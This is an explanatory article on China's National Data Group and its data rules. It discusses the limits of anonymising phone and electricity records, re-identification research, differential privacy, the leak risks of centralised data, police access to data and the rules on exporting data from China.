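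On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI, with 12 measures. Xinhua reports that the measures would encourage payment for data and improve the rules on who is liable when data passes between organisations. A phone company that shares records lawfully may still fear being blamed if the recipient leaks them. Clear limits on its liability would make it more willing to share. They would also make it less careful about whom it shares with, unless the recipient could pay for the damage.

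### Why removing names is not enough

The privacy law covers de-identified data, which can't identify a person without additional information, but not anonymised data, which can't be traced to anyone or restored. If China Mobile replaces every phone number with a code and keeps the list matching codes to numbers, the records are only de-identified.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to call their data anonymised. Mok (2025) reports that a draft standard, *Data Security Technology — Guidelines and Evaluation Methods for Anonymization of Personal Information*, would require anonymisation to be irreversible and the risk of re-identification to be extremely low. Officials are still working out how to apply anonymisation. Yicai reported that Shanghai announced plans in October 2026 for pilots in finance, commerce and health care.

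To produce the shop score, someone has to match phone records with meter records belonging to the same person. If both companies anonymised their records first, nobody could match them. Companies often match customers by using a public formula to turn phone numbers into codes. But Chinese mobile numbers have 11 digits and start with 1, so there are at most ten billion, and one graphics card can work out the code for every possible number in seconds. Anyone with the codes could then look up the phone numbers behind them. Adding a secret key to the formula would stop outsiders from doing this, but anyone who holds the key still could.

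The location records are also distinctive on their own. In a city with 10 million phones, about 2,000 might be near one antenna overnight. If one in 200 of those is near the shop during the working day, ten are left. If one in 100 such phones was near a certain clinic on Saturday morning, the shopkeeper's is probably the only one of the ten that was.

De Montjoye and colleagues tested this in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a European country. Each record gave the hour of a call or text and the antenna that handled it. The researchers drew a few of these points at random from one person's records and counted how many people matched all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people, and two singled out more than half.

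Blurring the records did surprisingly little to protect privacy. The share of people who could be singled out fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth.

The study's main limit is that a unique record still has no name on it. To identify the person, an attacker has to know the four points from another source, and real knowledge contains mistakes, while the researchers took their points from the records themselves. However, a bank is unusually well placed to identify people because it has customers' addresses and knows where and when they use their cards.

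The dataset was also small by Chinese standards, but a larger population offers little protection. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in 2021 that four points would still single out 93 percent of people in a population of 60 million. In 2025 Rocher and colleagues published a way to predict from smaller tests how well an identification technique will work on a larger population. National Data Group could use this method to check a sample before releasing any data.

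Electricity records have a similar weakness. In a 2013 study, Buchmann and colleagues re-identified 68 percent of the records from 180 households by comparing simple features of their electricity use. That sample is too small to tell us much about a whole province. Combining electricity records with phone records is more worrying, because a meter has a fixed address, and a phone that spends every night there probably belongs to someone who lives there.

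European regulators face the same difficulty. The EU's data protection board published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, and *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) notes that concerns about re-identification continue. In 2025, the EU's top court ruled that coded data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to reverse the code. The Chinese definition makes no such allowance. Read literally, it is a very hard standard for detailed location records to meet.

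### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it lowers the risk | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers about applicants who consent | The bank never sees a location record | The bank can't explore the data or train on it |
| Larger areas and longer periods | Fewer people stand out | The shop blurs into its neighbourhood before its owner is safe |
| Counts with random noise | Nobody can tell if one person is included | Small places become useless |
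| Artificial records that imitate real ones | No row belongs to a real person | The software may copy unusual people or leave them out |
| A secure site with checks on results | Users can't easily take copies away | Delays, staff costs and reliance on the site's operator |

Counts of phone users can reveal individuals' movements even without names. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing recovered individual movements with 73 to 91 percent accuracy from data that showed only how many users were in each area at each time. The team could connect one set of counts to the next because people mostly stay put at night and move predictably by day.

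Differential privacy is a mathematical defence against this kind of attack. It adds enough random noise to hide whether any one person is in the data. With a common type of noise, the average error in each count is:

average error = number of counts that one person can affect ÷ ε

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, a single count would be off by 2 on average, which hardly matters. Hourly counts over 30 days are much harder to protect, because one person can appear in all 720 of them. The average error in each count is then 1,440, or about 7 percent for a district with 20,000 phones. The same error would make the count for a street with 50 phones meaningless.

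Gadotti and colleagues reviewed anonymisation methods in 2024, found none that was perfect, and recommended combining modern techniques with tests against real attacks. For the shop score, the best safeguard may be to collect less data. If the bank asks only whether the shop used electricity on at least 20 of the last 30 days, the group doesn't need phone locations. The privacy law requires companies to collect only the data necessary for their purpose, so adding the locations might be illegal.

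### One company with many sources

In 2022 an anonymous seller offered data on a billion Chinese people for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000, and said it came from the Shanghai police. A sample included names, national identity numbers, phone numbers and crime reports. Journalists called some of the people in it, who confirmed the details. Security researchers found that a management page for the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year. The Chinese government has not publicly confirmed the leak.

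In 2024, attackers copied AT&T records from a cloud company's platform, covering about six months of calls and texts by nearly all of the American operator's mobile customers. In 2025, researchers working with the news site Cybernews found a publicly accessible database with 4 billion records, mostly about Chinese users, that appeared to combine data from several sources. The database went offline before they could identify its owner.

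Staff can also sell data. In August 2026 Chinese police announced ten cases of personal-data crime, some involving hacking and collusion by insiders, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In 2024 the American security company SpyCloud described Telegram channels that recruited insiders at Chinese telecom operators, banks and government agencies to look people up for a fee. A customer who wants someone's location and electricity use may now have to bribe people at two companies, but might need to bribe only one employee if the National Data Group linked the records.

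Supporters of controlled processing reply that the usual alternative, sending out copies of the data, is worse. When a phone company sends files to 30 banks and software firms, any of them can lose its copy. At a secure site like Jiangsu's, the banks and firms normally take away only results.

Suppose 30 companies each hold records on a different 10 million people, and each company has a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year. Now suppose a single site with better security holds the records on all 300 million people instead, and has a 1 percent chance of a leak.

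| | 30 companies | One site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | 45% | 1% |
| Records leaked per year, on average | 6 million | 3 million |
| Records lost in one leak | 10 million | 300 million |

Holding the data at a single site is safer on average than leaving it with the 30 companies, but the worst case is much worse. The single site may be riskier than the table suggests, because a leak of linked records does more harm and attackers will try harder to get them. The comparison also assumes that the 30 companies delete their copies. China Mobile and State Grid need their customer records to run their networks, so a central copy would add a new risk without removing much of the existing one.

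The group would therefore be safer if it connected sources without storing their data. The NDRC's infrastructure guidelines would allow this, and privacy-preserving computation can sometimes avoid creating a linked file. But a company that can query a hundred databases is still an attractive target, because a thief with its passwords could query them too. The group should have a separate password for each source and limit how many people one employee can look up, and the phone company should be able to cut the connection itself. The group has not published any security design, although one of its managers came from the internet regulator.

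### What the police can already obtain

The Chinese state can get people's records without the National Data Group. Under the Data Security Law, organisations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law does not require a judge's permission. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

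The police have also used the kinds of data that went into the invented shop score. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed a police app in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system behind the app tracked people's phones and flagged people who used unusual amounts of electricity.

The group could make it easier for police to get data from several provinces or industries. Without it, they may have to approach many organisations and deal with incompatible files. A national company could give them cleaned records with common identifiers from a single source. Police could also use its catalogue to find data that they didn't know existed. In *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework*, Johnson (2024) sees the 2025 data regulations as part of a continuing effort to assert state control over data, and a central data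 company would fit that effort.

No public source shows that the police have access to the group's systems or that officials created it for surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's warning about police use was about the national dataset platform. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the group is only weeks old and officials would probably keep such access secret. But the published plans describe a commercial business, and the group's logs could make it harder for a single officer to look up a neighbour unnoticed.

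The legal protections are much weaker against the state than against companies. If a company misuses personal information and causes harm, it must pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault. If a state body fails to protect personal information, the privacy law provides for correction by a higher authority and discipline for the officials responsible. The group could make abuse easier to detect by publishing how many official requests for data it receives, as many American technology companies do. Chinese law does not require this, and secrecy rules might prevent it.

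### Foreign buyers and data leaving China

Chinese law doesn't generally stop foreign-owned companies from buying data in China. A foreign bank's Shanghai subsidiary could buy the shop score on much the same terms as a Chinese bank, though the government could review the deal if the data affected national security. If the subsidiary sent the score to London or let staff there view it, that would count as exporting data.

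The internet regulator relaxed its export rules in March 2024. The main thresholds, counted from 1 January each year, are:

| Data leaving China | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No special procedure |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or certification |
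| Non-sensitive information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A security assessment by the regulator |
| Important data, in any amount | A security assessment by the regulator |

Phone locations are sensitive, so a file on just 10,000 customers would need an assessment. Under stricter rules, operators of critical infrastructure may need one for less data. Free-trade zones can exempt data that is not on their restricted lists. The group's address is in such a zone, but the exemption would help only if the zone had a suitable list.

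Anonymised data can leave China without these privacy procedures if it is not "important data", which gives sellers another reason to claim that their data is anonymous. A company that sends an AI model abroad may also be exporting personal information, even if it sends no dataset, if the model has memorised customers' movements.

Organisations need official approval before they give a foreign court or police force data stored in China, and they can be fined up to 5 million yuan for doing so without it. A bank with a parent company in New York could therefore break Chinese law by complying with an American court order.

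Since April 2025, the United States has also generally barred American companies from selling large amounts of sensitive personal data, including precise phone locations, to Chinese companies. The National Data Group would have great difficulty buying such data there, even if the companies' customers agreed.
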